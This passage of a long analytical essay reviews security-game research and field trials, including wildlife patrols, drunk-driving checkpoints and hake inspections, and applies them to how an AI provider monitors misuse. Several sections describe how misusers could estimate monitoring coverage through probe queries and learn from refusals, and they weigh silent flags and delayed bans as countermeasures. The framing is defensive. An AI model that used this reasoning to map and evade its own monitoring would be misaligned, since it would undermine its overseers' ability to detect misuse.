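PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) helps rangers decide where to patrol in parks far too large for them to cover. A machine-learning model divides a park into one-kilometre squares and predicts how likely rangers are to find signs of poaching in each. The model learns from patrol records and features such as rivers, roads and animal density. A planner then designs patrol routes from these predictions, using a game in which poachers are not perfectly rational. The field tests below evaluated the predictions but not the game.

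*AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) describes two tests in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. In the first, rangers spent a month in two rarely patrolled areas that the model considered risky. They found three sets of snares, which was better than 91% of earlier months, but the test included no low-risk areas for comparison. The second test lasted eight months and covered 27 areas that the model had rated as high or low risk. Rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk ones.

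The difference is large, but Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) note in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* that only 9% of the areas in that test were high-risk, so the figure comes from a small area. They ran more extensive tests in Murchison Falls National Park, also in Uganda, and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They chose areas that rangers had rarely patrolled, so that the model could not just repeat old patrol patterns, and did not tell the rangers the predicted risk of each area. The table gives the number of squares rangers patrolled and the number where they found poaching.

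| Test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | None |

The Cambodian results are more convincing than the Ugandan ones. In the first Murchison Falls test, rangers walked about 4 kilometres per high-risk square and only 1.3 per low-risk one, and rangers who walk further find more. Per kilometre walked, they found poaching in about twice as many low-risk squares as high-risk ones. But that comparison understates poaching in the high-risk squares, because a square counts only once however many snares it contains. In the first Srepok test, rangers walked between 2.3 and 2.8 kilometres per square at every risk level. They found poaching in a third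 of the high-risk squares and none of the low-risk ones, so the model's predictions were clearly useful.

Other figures from this work are weaker evidence. Rangers at Srepok removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with two or three hundred in a typical month, but the number of rangers there had more than doubled since 2016. Xu and colleagues themselves criticise the first Queen Elizabeth test for relying on a comparison with past months. They also report that allowing for uncertainty in the predictions increased snare detection by 30% on average, but they calculated this by scoring planned routes with the model's own predictions, much as ARMOR's developers scored their airport schedules with the payoffs the program was maximising.

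The tests give good evidence that past patrol records can help rangers find snares. No test compared randomised patrols with going to the riskiest squares every week, so they do not show that randomising works better. An AI provider could also benefit from predicting which accounts or topics tend to involve misuse, without solving a game. It would have to be careful about learning from its past cases, because they would include only the misuse it caught, just as the rangers' records include only the snares they found.

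### What poachers do after a patrol

Rangers remove only an estimated 10% of snares and rarely meet a poacher. In Queen Elizabeth National Park, they recorded 89,491 patrol observations between 2010 and 2016. Of these, 2,063 were signs of poaching, 111 were sightings of poachers, and 54 of the sightings led to arrests or fines. If patrols are worthwhile, it is probably because they deter poaching.

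Earlier studies had mostly failed to find clear evidence of this. One difficulty is that rangers who search harder find more snares, so a fall in finds may only mean that they searched less. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory on the Ground*, tried to separate the two effects using patrol records from Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls. For each square kilometre, they estimated

log-odds of finding poaching = *a* + *β* × (current patrol effort) + *γ* × (past patrol effort)

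where *a* represents how attractive that square is to poachers. Current effort affects how much the rangers find. A negative *γ* means that they find less after heavier patrolling in the past, even if they search equally hard now.

The estimate of *γ* was negative for both parks and for every period the team tried, from one month to a year. The yearly estimate was −0.306, which means that a one-standard-deviation increase in patrolling one year reduced the odds of finding poaching the next year by about 26%. Past finds had a larger effect, reducing the odds by about 40% on the same yearly measure. Xu and colleagues suggest that poachers seldom see a patrol but do notice when a snare is gone.

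The team then added past finds in the surrounding squares and found that these made poaching more likely, with coefficients between 0.38 and 0.56, or a 47–75% increase in the odds. They conclude that poachers move to nearby areas instead of leaving the park.

This may be true, but there is a simpler explanation. A poacher who is active in one part of the park for several months will probably leave snares in several adjoining squares, so finding snares in one square would predict finding them in the next, even if nobody had moved. The term for each square's attractiveness allows for permanent differences between squares, but not for temporary bursts of activity.

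The result for past finds has a related problem. The model fits an average for each square, and a period with unusually many finds will tend to be followed by periods closer to or below that average, whether or not anyone was deterred. The result for patrol effort is less vulnerable to this, but it is still not an experiment because rangers chose where to patrol. The yearly estimates of *β* and *γ* for the two parks are identical to three decimal places, which would be quite a coincidence in separate data, so the second park may not add much confirmation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) reports the same pattern of deterrence and displacement in Queen Elizabeth, using patrols in neighbouring squares, but rangers may patrol an area more heavily because poaching there is rising.

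### Predictable against unpredictable enforcement

Economists have run two randomised trials, in India and Chile, that come closer to the central question. Both compared more predictable with less predictable enforcement, though neither used a security game to set the schedules.

Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, worked with police in the Indian state of Rajasthan, who almost never checked for drunk driving. In 2010 and 2011 the researchers randomly assigned 147 police stations to run checkpoints and 76 to a control group. Surveyors visited control stations on 925 nights and saw seven checkpoints. Each police chief first ranked the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. At 75 stations, the police always used the best road, where possible on the best day of the week. At the other 72, they moved among the three roads on random days.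 The campaigns lasted one to three months, with one to three checkpoints a week from 7 to 10 p.m. The police carried out about 63% of the checkpoints assigned.

Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 35% and deaths by 36% over the campaign and the following 90 days. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, with an estimated reduction in accidents of about 8%. The difference between the two strategies was statistically significant for accidents (p = 0.013) but not for deaths. The paper's abstract gives reductions of 17% and 25% for rotating checkpoints, but according to the main text these are averages across both strategies.

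Rotating the checkpoints made them less predictable, but it also spread them over three roads instead of one. The police might have achieved much the same by visiting the three roads in a regular order, which the trial did not test. The trial shows that always using the best road was a mistake, but not how much the randomness contributed.

The Chilean trial better isolates the effect of predictability. Chile bans the sale of hake each September, when the fish reproduce. Vendors travel in groups between neighbourhood markets, setting up at each on particular days of the week. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, randomly assigned 83 of these groups to receive government inspections and 23 to receive none. Inspectors visited 39 of the 83 groups on a regular weekly schedule. For the other 44, they varied the days but kept the number of weekly visits the same. A vendor caught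 selling hake lost the fish and had to pay a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

The researchers sent mystery shoppers to try to buy hake rather than rely on the inspectors' records. Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling it by 19 percentage points compared with the control group. Predictable inspections reduced it by 6 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two was statistically significant (p = 0.036).

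This is probably the best field evidence for randomising. It is also more relevant to a provider than the evidence from airports, because the vendors were ordinary people repeatedly breaking a rule for money, and inspectors could not watch all of them. But the unpredictable schedule was simple and did not weight markets by their value to the vendors, so the trial provides little evidence on whether solving a game would have improved it. Another drawback of the unpredictable schedule was that inspectors had to be on call for longer.

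### How quickly offenders adapted

In Rajasthan, drivers began to avoid fixed checkpoints within weeks. The police caught an average of 1.26 drunk drivers or motorcyclists per checkpoint. At fixed locations, this number fell by about 0.10 with each week of the campaign, while at rotating ones it hardly changed. Each additional weekly checkpoint also reduced the number caught per night at fixed locations by about 0.5, but there was no such fall where the police rotated.

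Drivers did not simply move to the next road, though. After the campaigns, the police ran one more checkpoint at each station, always on the second-best road. Where checkpoints had rotated, they caught 63% fewer drunk drivers than in the control group. Where checkpoints had been fixed, they caught 32% fewer, even though that road had never been checked. The 32% figure is imprecise, but a further analysis suggests a real fall that faded after about 39 days. Apparently some drivers who saw a checkpoint on the main road assumed that there were others. A misuser blocked in one domain might likewise assume, at least for a while, that the provider is monitoring the others.

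Sober drivers also avoided the checkpoints. Drunk drivers probably made up only 2–3% of traffic past the checkpoints, but that traffic fell by much more. Banerjee and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that sober drivers may have wanted to avoid delays or harassment, or may have been breaking other rules.

The researchers also fitted a model in which drivers learn about a road's risk only by driving on it. They used it to simulate how a police station could best use 20 checkpoints over 120 days. Given drivers' initial beliefs, the best plan spread the checkpoints over 100 days and put 60% of them on the two less popular roads. This would reduce drink-driving by 67%, or by 72% if the police announced a similar campaign beforehand. If drivers already had accurate beliefs about how the police behave, the best plan was a 20-day campaign with 90% of checkpoints on the main road, which would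 reduce drink-driving by 97%.

These simulations suggest that announcing enforcement can help, and that the best allocation depends heavily on what offenders believe, whereas in the standard security game they already know the probabilities. But the exact numbers are unreliable. For example, the model's estimate of how much drivers dislike meeting a checkpoint has a standard error almost as large as the estimate itself.

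In Chile, vendors adapted within the month-long ban, mostly by changing how they sold hake. In markets that received inspections but no publicity campaign, the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake fell by 18 percentage points. The share selling hake in any form fell by only 13 points, which was not statistically significant, so counting only the fish on display would have overstated the inspections' effect. Some vendors hid the fish in coolers behind their price boards. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it before the ban, though many admitted to mystery shoppers that it was fresh. Inspectors were less likely to fine vendors who made this claim to them.

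Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that every inspection discourages vendors from selling, because they come to expect more inspections, but also lets them learn what inspectors overlook. More frequent inspections could therefore work less well, at least in the short run. In the trial, frequent inspections reduced sales by 7 points and infrequent ones by 16. They present this as evidence that frequent inspections backfire, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). The idea is still worth taking seriously for AI systems, since a misuser can learn from every blocked query.

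Telling customers about the ban worked about as well as inspecting the vendors. Letters, flyers and posters reduced the share of stalls selling any hake by 13 percentage points, and the government later expanded that campaign.

The table shows which parts of the case for security games each study tested. None of the studies compared a schedule optimised by a game with a simple lottery weighted by risk.

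| Study | Prediction of where offences happen | Randomisation against a predictable schedule | Adaptation by offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles fare inspections | Partly, by using ridership data | No, both schedules were random | No, the trial was too short |
| Los Angeles counter-terrorism exercise | No | No | No |
| PAWS field tests | Yes | No | No |
| Patrol records from Ugandan parks | No | No | Yes, but without an experiment |
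| Rajasthan checkpoints | No, police chiefs chose the roads | Yes, combined with spreading checks over more roads | Yes |
| Chilean fish markets | No | Yes | Yes |

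## What the attacker can observe

In a standard security game, the attacker knows every coverage probability in advance. Drivers in Rajasthan and fish vendors in Chile learned about enforcement by encountering it. How much this difference matters depends on what an attacker can see, and four kinds of knowledge are easy to confuse.

| What the attacker might know | Standard security game | AI service |
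|---|---|---|
| The policy: what the defender forbids and roughly how it enforces the rules | Yes | Mostly, because providers publish their rules |
| The coverage of each target | Yes, exactly | Only by estimating it |
| The actual draw, such as which terminals have dogs today | No | Not before sending the query |
| Whether the defender noticed a given attempt | Left out, because the game ends after one attack | At once after a refusal, later after a ban, not at all after a silent flag |

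Most models assume that attackers cannot see any of the day's randomly chosen security assignments. Xu, Jiang and colleagues call such leaks a significant practical concern in *Security Games with Information Leakage*. At an airport, the usual justification for the assumption is that an attack takes too much planning for someone to spot a gap and strike at once. An AI provider has a better justification, because it can wait until a query arrives before deciding at random whether to inspect it.

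Much of a provider's monitoring is not randomized, though. A classifier with a fixed threshold will normally classify the same query the same way every time, so a misuser can learn as much about that query from one refusal as from a hundred.

### When the defender need not know whether anyone is watching

If attackers cannot observe coverage, it is more natural to model both sides as choosing at the same time. The usual solution is then a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could gain by changing only its own. This can differ greatly from the Stackelberg solution. In the earlier game of Up and Down, the leader gets 2 when both players choose at once and almost 3.5 by committing first. A defender who doesn't know whether attackers are watching therefore seems to face a dilemma about which solution to follow.

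*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Yin, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2010) showed that in many security games, any Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy, so the defender does not have to choose between the two. This holds when every part of a permitted schedule is itself permitted. For example, a patrol that may cover terminals 1 and 2 may also cover terminal 1 alone.

The longer version of the paper, by Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), gives the proof. Suppose a Stackelberg strategy left the attacker with more than the lowest payoff the defender could force. The defender could then add a little coverage to all of the attacker's favourite targets, keep them equally attractive, and do better whichever one the attacker hit, so the original strategy would not have been the best commitment. A Stackelberg strategy must therefore hold the attacker to that lowest payoff,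 and the strategies that do this are exactly the defender's Nash strategies. The proof needs the condition on schedules because the defender has to be able to adjust coverage one target at a time.

In the earlier example with three domains of misuse, the provider's coverage was 0.6 for weapons, 0.4 for malware and nothing for spam. By this result, the provider should choose the same coverage if misusers cannot see it. In the Nash equilibrium, however, the misuser chooses weapons one time in 21, just often enough that the provider has no reason to move coverage. The provider then loses 4.76 on average, compared with about 3 when the misuser can see the coverage and the provider makes malware slightly more attractive than weapons.

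The result also assumes that an attacker who sees nothing can work out the equilibrium, which requires knowing the defender's payoffs. It therefore does not cover a misuser who guesses. Korzhyk and colleagues concede that the assumption is hard to justify in practice.

### Tours and multiple attacks

Air marshals do not meet the condition because they have to fly whole tours. A marshal could in principle travel one leg as a civilian, but would have to be prepared not to intervene if that flight were hijacked, and attackers would have to believe that.

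Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which one guard must cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker never wants to hit targets 3 or 4, so in a simultaneous game the guard always covers the first pair. The attacker then hits target 2, and the defender gets −2. If the defender instead commits to covering the first pair only half the time, and the attacker is watching, target 1 becomes just as attractive as target 2. An attack on target 1 gives the defender 9.5, which is 11.5 more than before. Such cases seem to be rare. The team generated 1,000 random games for each of many settings, and with a single attack, the Stackelberg strategy was also a Nash strategy in more than 94% of them. Adding more possible schedules reduced the exceptions to zero.

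A provider whose reviewers can read any one conversation easily meets the condition. It has more reason to worry about attackers who strike several targets, where the team found many more exceptions. In one of the team's examples, the defender has one guard for three targets and the attacker hits two. The defender loses 11 if target 1 is attacked unguarded and 10 if it is attacked guarded. For each of the other targets, it loses 3 if the target is attacked unguarded and nothing if it is attacked guarded. The attacker prefers target 1. The table gives the defender's payoff, assuming that an attacker who cannot see the coverage plays the Nash strategy.

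| Coverage of targets 1, 2 and 3 | Attacker sees it | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| ⅔, ⅙, ⅙ (Stackelberg) | −5 | −12.83 |
| 0, ½, ½ (Nash) | −12.5 | −12.5 |

The guard is almost useless at target 1 once an attack has begun, but visible coverage there keeps the attacker away. In this example the defender should commit to the Stackelberg strategy if there is more than about a 4% chance that the attacker can see it. Some AI misuse may be similar. If a provider detects a dangerous exchange only after the user has the answer, detection does little to undo the harm, so monitoring helps mainly by deterring misusers who know about it beforehand.

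*Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) gives the follower a fixed probability of seeing the leader's strategy. In one of its games, which is not a security game, the leader gets about 9.1 by committing if the follower always sees the strategy, and 0.5 if the follower never does. If the follower sees it 99% of the time, the leader can still get about 9.0, but has to choose between two mirror-image strategies by tossing a coin and keep the result secret from a follower who isn't watching. The leader doesn't need this coin toss in security games with a single attack and flexible schedules, because the ordinary Stackelberg strategy remains an equilibrium strategy whatever the chance of being observed.

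Misusers of an AI service see some of the provider's actions, such as refusals, but not others, such as flags. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, introduced a model for games in which the attacker observes only some of the defender's actions.

### Learning coverage from samples

Real attackers are more likely to have watched for a while than to know everything or nothing. In *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, An, Kempe and colleagues model an attacker who starts with a belief about the defender's strategy, watches a fixed number of draws, updates the belief and attacks the target that looks best. If the attacker begins with no strong view, the believed probability of an allocation is

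(times seen + 1) / (total observations + number of possible allocations)

More observations do not always help the attacker. Suppose one guard protects two targets worth 1 and 0.99. The defender's best expected payoff is −0.497 against an attacker who makes one observation and −0.469 against one who makes two. An attacker who has seen the guard once at each target thinks the targets are equally protected and attacks the slightly more valuable one. The defender can exploit this by putting the guard at that target about 61% of the time. An and colleagues warn that such a strategy could backfire badly if the defender is slightly wrong about how long the attacker has watched.

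In tests on random games with payoffs between −100 and 100, planning for a fully informed attacker reduced the defender's average payoff by 49 points when the attacker had made only one observation, and by 26 points when the attacker had made ten. These losses depend on what attackers believed at the start. In the default setting, attackers assumed that all five targets had equal coverage, and held this belief as firmly as if they had already made 55 observations, so ten more would hardly shift it. Much of the gain from planning for limited observation therefore came from exploiting a mistaken belief that the defender knew about. An AI provider would rarely know so much about the people misusing its systems.

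People seem to hold on to their initial guesses to some extent. In experiments by Pita et al. (2010), 218 people played 2,960 games with four levels of observability, and defenders did better with a model that allowed for this anchoring as well as for other errors.

Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, argue that defenders can often ignore the limits on what an attacker has observed. Their result covers zero-sum games, where the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains. In these games, a defender who plans for a fully informed attacker can only benefit from the attacker's ignorance, and gives up little by not exploiting it further. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and one guard who covers one target, their proof shows that the defender gives up at most about 0.17 when the attacker has made 1,000 observations. After 30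 observations the limit is 0.74, which is a weak guarantee. They also give a game that is not zero-sum in which the defender gives up about 0.5 however long the attacker watches.

An AI provider's game is probably not zero-sum, and its misusers can collect samples quickly. Someone who checks a target *n* times, when its true coverage is *c*, estimates that coverage with a standard error of

√(*c*(1 − *c*) / *n*)

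If coverage at an airport is 0.4, an attacker who visits daily for 30 days can estimate it with a standard error of 0.09, and would still be unsure whether the true figure was 0.3 or 0.5. At the same coverage, someone misusing an AI system could use a program to send a thousand probe queries in an afternoon and get a standard error of 0.015, assuming they find out whether the provider inspected each query.

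A misuser's sampling errors can hurt the provider as well as the misuser. In the example with three domains, the provider set coverage at 0.61 for weapons and 0.39 for malware, so that a misuser who knew these numbers would slightly prefer malware, which causes the provider a smaller loss. Suppose instead that the misuser estimates coverage from 30 probes in each domain and chooses between those two domains. The advantage of malware is so small that the misuser will wrongly prefer weapons about 44% of the time, and the provider's expected loss rises from about 3 to about 19. Even after 1,000 probes in each domain, the misuser makes this mistake 18% of the time and the expected loss is nearly 10.

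The provider can fix this by leaving a wider margin. With coverage of 0.75 for weapons and 0.25 for malware, a misuser with 30 probes almost never chooses weapons, and the expected loss falls to about 3.8. The provider could also announce that it monitors weapons requests most heavily, if misusers would believe the announcement.

An attacker who knows less may be more dangerous when the defender relies on steering the attacker towards a less harmful target. Kim and colleagues view full observation as a cautious assumption, which is right when the two sides' interests are directly opposed but may be wrong in this case.

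### What a probe costs

The calculation above treats probes as free. An, Brown and colleagues, in *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, give each observation a fixed cost and let the attacker decide after each one whether to attack or keep watching. Each new observation changes the attacker's beliefs less than the one before, while the cost stays the same, so at some point the attacker stops. For an attacker who starts with no strong view, they prove that the number of observations cannot exceed roughly

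(largest difference between uncaught and caught payoffs) / (cost per observation) − (number of possible allocations)

In the three-domain example, the largest difference is 12, for weapons, and there are three ways to assign the single unit of coverage. If the time and trouble of a probe reduce the misuser's payoff by only 0.01, the limit is nearly 1,200 probes. If the provider treats a probe like any other misuse and imposes a loss of 2 when it catches one, then with coverage of 0.4 the misuser loses 0.8 per probe on average, and the limit drops to 12. The model assumes the attacker learns more than a real misuser would, since each observation reveals the defender's whole allocation for the day, whereas a query reveals at most what happened to that query.

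Bans work in a similar way. If each inspected probe leads to a ban, an attacker facing coverage of 0.4 gets an average of 2.5 probes from each account, so collecting a sample of 1,000 probes would use up about 400 accounts. How much that deters attackers depends on the price of replacement accounts.

The Stackelberg model treats observation and attack as separate acts, as they are at an airport. On an AI service, a probe query may itself be an attempt at misuse, and the misuser keeps whatever gets through. With coverage of 0.4, a malware request is worth 2.8 on average to the misuser even after subtracting the expected sanction, so the misuser gains while learning about the monitoring. The sanction would have to rise from 2 to more than 9 before the average attempt produced a loss. If inspection blocks a query without any further penalty, the misuser loses almost nothing by trying again.

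### Secrecy and selective disclosure

Researchers have long disagreed about how much defenders should hide. A common argument for secrecy is that heavy protection can alert attackers to a target's importance. In a review of secrecy and deception in homeland security, Zhuang and Bier also found many cases in which disclosure helps the defender. The standard security game tends to favor disclosure, because a commitment can influence only attackers who learn about it.

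The defender can also publish its coverage probabilities and then selectively reveal which targets are actually protected, as Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues propose in *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*. In their example, nine air marshals protect 20 equally important flights, so each flight has a 0.45 probability of being protected. An attacker gains 1 on an unprotected flight and loses 1 on a protected one, which makes an attack worth 0.1 on average. The defender gains 1 from catching an attacker and loses 2 from missing one, so an attack is worth −0.65 to it on average. If nobody attacks, both sides get zero.

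Now the captain announces a marshal on every flight that has one, and on 82% of the flights that don't. Passengers hear the announcement on 90% of flights, and it is true on exactly half of those. An attacker who hears it can expect to gain nothing by attacking, and stays away under the usual rule for ties. On the other 10% of flights the captain says nothing, so the attacker knows there is no marshal and attacks. The defender's expected payoff improves from −0.65 to −0.2, while the attacker's stays at 0.1.

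The method works only if attackers cannot tell for themselves whether a marshal is on board. The defender also has to stay silent on some unprotected flights, where an attack is then certain to succeed, because the attacker would learn nothing from an announcement made on every flight. Xu and colleagues prove that signalling does not help the defender in zero-sum games, where there is no outcome that both sides want to avoid. It can help when the defender loses more from an attack than the attacker gains. *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, by Xu, Freeman and colleagues, extends the approach to games in which one side has private information, as misusers do about their aims.

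A provider could try something similar by warning some users, before they confirm a request, that it will inspect what they send. For weapons requests with coverage of 0.6, the misuser gains 10 if uncaught and loses only 2 if caught. To deter the misuser, the provider therefore needs at least five honest warnings for each false one, compared with one on the flights. It could warn on 72% of requests, and its expected loss from a misuser interested only in weapons would fall from 40 to 28. A heavier sanction would allow more false warnings. But harmless users would also receive them, and people might stop believing the company's other statements.

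### Refusals, silent flags and delayed bans

Providers publish their rules, and sometimes a count of police referrals or the share of traffic they flag, but a misuser cannot work out the chance of being caught from these. Misusers learn much more from refusals. A refusal prevents the harm in that exchange, but it also shows the misuser that this wording failed. If the provider instead flags requests silently, the user gets an answer whether or not a request is flagged. Even 1,000 probes then provide no direct estimate of coverage, but the provider allows whatever harm the answers do. This may be acceptable for spam, where one more message matters little and a record of the whole campaign is useful. It would be reckless for a request where a single good answer could help someone build a weapon. A provider can refuse such requests openly without revealing whether it has also flagged the account,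 so the misuser does not know whether a ban is coming.

Online games have long delayed bans to make it harder for people who write cheats to work out what gave them away. Valve's anti-cheat system, for example, may ban a player days or weeks after it detects a cheat. Suppose a misuser tries ten approaches a day and the provider detects one of them. An immediate ban suggests that the most recent approach was detected, whereas after a two-week delay the misuser has about 140 approaches to consider.

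The delay slows learning but doesn't prevent it, because a misuser with ten accounts can try a different approach on each and wait to see which accounts survive. It also gives the misuser two more weeks of access, which in a game means some more spoiled matches but on an AI service could mean more fraud. Delay makes most sense where the harm builds up slowly and a working method of evasion would spread to many other people.

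Secrecy is harder on people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a service has ten million accounts, 1,000 of them belonging to misusers, and flags 90% of the misusers and 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag 900 misusers and about 5,000 innocent people. If it tells everyone it flags, the innocent people can object, but the 900 misusers learn that they need to change their methods. If it tells nobody, most of its errors go uncorrected, and it loses the complaints that would have shown where its classifier goes wrong.

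A reasonable compromise is to say nothing to the user while a flag leads only to closer inspection, and to notify them once it has consequences such as a ban. The notice could name the rule and offer an appeal without identifying the query or signal that triggered the flag. This protects the monitoring fairly well but weakens the appeal, because users can't easily rebut an accusation without knowing which conversation it refers to. Delay makes this harder, since an innocent user may not remember what they asked two weeks ago. The provider can compensate by having a person read the flagged conversation before any lasting ban, so that a fair result doesn't depend entirely on what the user is told.

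## Attackers who do not choose perfectly

An attacker who knows every coverage probability may still pick the wrong target. People often miss the best choice because they have limited time, information and ability to calculate, which economists call bounded rationality. The standard security game assumes perfect choices, and a defender who plans for them can lose a lot when attackers choose poorly.

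### Quantal response

The most common model of an imperfect attacker is quantal response, in which people choose better options more often, but not always. If *U*ᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff from target *i*, the probability of an attack on that target is

*q*ᵢ = exp(*λU*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*λU*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the targets. The parameter *λ* measures how closely the attacker's choices follow the payoffs. At zero the attacker picks at random, and as *λ* grows the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best target. Its size depends on the units. If every payoff were ten times as large, a *λ* of 0.1 would predict the same behaviour as a *λ* of 1 does now.

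In the earlier example with three domains of misuse, coverage of 0.6 for weapons, 0.4 for malware and 0 for spam gives the misuser expected payoffs of 2.8, 2.8 and 2. With *λ* = 1, about 41% of attacks are on weapons, 41% on malware and 18% on spam, although a misuser who chose perfectly would never pick spam.

A misuser who chooses spam does little damage, but imperfect choices, like the sampling errors described earlier, make it harder to steer the misuser towards malware. At coverage of 0.61 and 0.39, a misuser with *λ* = 1 still chooses weapons 37% of the time. If the provider loses 1 from an uncaught spam request, its expected loss rises from about 3 to almost 16.

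The best coverage against this misuser is about 0.8 for weapons and 0.2 for malware. Weapons requests are then worth 0.4 to the misuser and malware requests 4.4, so fewer than 2% of attacks are on weapons and the provider's expected loss falls to about 4. The provider would also lose 4 to a misuser who chose perfectly, so the wider margin raises its loss by about 1 if the misuser makes no mistakes and lowers it by about 12 if *λ* is 1.

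The Coast Guard's PROTECT was, as far as Shieh and colleagues knew, the first security system in the field to use quantal response.

### Experiments with eight gates

Most of the evidence for these models comes from a game based on Los Angeles airport, in which three guards protect eight gates. Players see what they could win or lose at each gate, and usually the exact probability that a guard is there, before choosing one gate to attack. The researchers compare how well different guarding strategies do against the players' choices.

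Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested a strategy called COBRA with paid engineering students playing the attackers. COBRA assumes that the attacker might choose any target whose expected payoff is within a fixed margin of the best, and prepares for whichever of those choices would hurt the defender most. It can also allow for attackers who stay close to an initial guess that all targets are equally covered. In one of the four games, when players could see the exact coverage probabilities, the defender's average payoff was −0.33 with COBRA and −2.19 with a strategy that assumed perfect choices. Only one player in eight made a choice as good for the defender as the second strategy assumed.

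The version of COBRA that scored −0.33 assumed that players were still anchored after seeing the probabilities, and the team had expected it to do badly. In another game, the strategy that assumed perfect choices did significantly better than COBRA when players saw the probabilities. COBRA overtook that strategy only after the team changed COBRA's settings.

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, then compared COBRA with strategies that plan for quantal response. At least 80 online workers played each game. They received 50 cents plus a cent for each point, and typically spent 28 minutes playing 40 games. The quantal response strategies did significantly better than COBRA in five of the seven games, and better than the strategy that assumes attackers choose perfectly in six.

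About two thirds of the choices were not the best available. Quantal response predicted individual players' choices no better than the assumption of perfect choice did, because it always assigns the highest probability to the best target. It was much better at predicting how many players' choices would spread across the gates, with an error of about 0.22 on one measure, compared with 0.76 for the assumption of perfect choice.

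COBRA's fixed margin was a weakness. In one game it left a gate unguarded because the gate offered players only 1 point, while the best gate was worth about 3.2 on average. About 10% of players took the certain point, and the defender lost 6 points to each of them. Some misusers may also prefer safe gains, so a provider should not assume that they will ignore an unmonitored domain because it offers little.

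### Limiting the cost of mistakes

A strategy built on a model of people's mistakes can fail badly if the model is wrong. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed MATCH, which does not try to predict mistakes but limits what they can cost:

defender's extra loss ≤ *β* × attacker's loss from the mistake

Suppose an attacker chooses a target worth 2 points less to them than their best option. With *β* = 1, the defender ends up at most 2 points worse off than if the attacker had chosen that best option. Setting *β* to zero gives the defender the same guarantee as maximin, the strategy with the best worst-case outcome. A very large *β* gives the ordinary Stackelberg strategy.

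In 100 games, each with 25 to 42 online players, MATCH did significantly better than the quantal response strategy in 42 games and significantly worse in 6. The players' choices differed significantly from the quantal response predictions in 83 of the games. The team estimated *λ* separately for 15 games and got values from 0.01 to 1.39, so a value learned in one game may be of little use in another. MATCH still won 8 of those 15 games and lost none, but the team had chosen all 15 from games MATCH had already won.

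Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, responded with a better model of mistakes. Their subjective utility quantal response, or SUQR, keeps the quantal response formula but replaces expected payoff with a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁ × coverage + *w*₂ × reward + *w*₃ × penalty

SUQR adds the coverage probability to the payoffs, though calculating expected value requires multiplying them. But people may well decide by a rule of thumb like this. The weights estimated from 33 players' choices were −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty, so raising coverage by 0.1 puts players off about as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points. In a separate set of 100 games, SUQR's predictions were statistically consistent with players' choices in 51%, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

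The two models can give very different predictions. In the three-domain example, quantal response predicts that 18% of attacks would be on unmonitored spam. The share would be 88% if misusers weighed coverage, reward and penalty as these players did. The weights come from a different game, so neither figure is a forecast, but a provider that chose the wrong model could be badly mistaken about where misuse would go.

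The table shows how often each strategy gave the defender a significantly better result.

| Comparison | First wins | No clear difference | Second wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH against quantal response, online players | 42 | 52 | 6 |
| SUQR against MATCH, online players | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| SUQR against an improved MATCH, online players | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| SUQR against MATCH, intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
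| SUQR against MATCH, 24 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| The same, with SUQR's weights estimated again | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The improved version of MATCH used SUQR's scores and a *β* chosen with SUQR's help. With the same information about how people choose, it closed most of the gap. A good description of attackers therefore seems to matter more than whether the defender uses that description to predict their mistakes or to limit the damage. SUQR did best when the team had data from the same kind of game, which a provider facing a new kind of misuse would not have.

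### Players who learn from success

In all of these experiments, each game was a separate problem. But misusers come back. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues studied attackers who return. Online players took the part of poachers in a park of 25 squares with nine rangers. They could see the animals and the probability of meeting a ranger in each square. Each version of the game had five rounds and took about two weeks. An average of 38 people per version completed all five rounds, and they earned $7.60 on average. After each round, the researchers used the players' choices to update the rangers' strategy.

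Of the players who succeeded in one round, 75% chose a similar square in the next, compared with 52% of those who failed. Kar and colleagues take this as evidence that players learn from success and failure. It probably is, but players who fail are also more likely to have chosen heavily guarded squares, and they may have switched because they noticed the choice was bad rather than because it failed. Comparing players who chose equally guarded squares would help separate the two explanations.

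Their model, SHARP, adds this learning to SUQR. It scores each kind of square by its past attacks, as

(successes − failures) / (successes + failures)

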